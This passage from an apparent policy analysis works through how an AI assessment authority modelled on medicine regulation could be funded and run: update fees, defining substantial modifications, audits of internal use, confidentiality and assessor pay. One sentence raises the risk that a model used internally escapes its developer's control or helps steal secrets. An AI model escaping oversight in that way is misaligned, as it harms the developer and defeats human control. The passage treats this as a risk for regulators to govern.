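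An AI authority would therefore have to finish its assessment within weeks, which leaves little time for a long exchange of questions. Assessors could start while the developer was still training the model and designing its tests, but the model would change during the assessment, and they would have to repeat some of the work on the final version.

An AI developer can change a model, its safeguards or the software around it at any time after release, whereas a medicine's maker needs permission for significant changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend stating the conditions under which a finding holds and withdrawing it automatically when those conditions change. They propose periodic reviews of matters that change slowly, such as company governance, checks on major releases and incidents as they happen, and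 automated monitoring for the rest.

A fee for each new model would not cover the assessment of later updates. Suppose each of the 12 models has four important updates a year, and one team spends 200 hours assessing each update. That adds 9,600 hours, or six more full-time assessors, at a cost of $2.88 million excluding computing and coordination. An annual charge of $240,000 per model would pay for the extra hours.

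The authority would also have to define when an update counts as a new model. If a new model cost $1 million to assess and an update cost nothing, some developers would call their new models updates. The FRONTIER Act would leave the definition of a "substantial modification" to the Under Secretary. A definition based on capabilities would be harder to evade than one based on the model's name, but someone would have to test the model's capabilities before applying it.

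Some of the most important changes may never lead to a release. Outside its trials, a medicine has little effect on the public until people take it, but an AI developer can use a powerful model internally for months, and the model might escape the developer's control or help someone steal the developer's secrets. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI. A release fee would not fund that work, but a levy or a fee for an annual company assessment could.

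Secrecy limits how widely an authority can share the work. Drug companies also give regulators confidential data. Patents usually protect a medicine even after outsiders learn its formula, but anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model. Two teams of four give eight people access to sensitive information, and a committee with members from 30 countries would add many more. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. A professor who teaches in another country could hardly spend six weeks on those premises at short notice, so fewer experts would be available than the pool lists.

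The difference in pay could weaken the scheme over time. EMA's payments can cover civil-service salaries, but an AI authority would have to compete for staff with AI developers. If that competition raised the cost of an assessor by half, to $450 an hour, a fee fixed at $1 million would buy about 1,330 hours instead of 2,000. Adjusting the fee for general inflation would not cover that increase. Tying the fee to assessors' pay would raise it to about $1.4 million, which the developers could easily afford.
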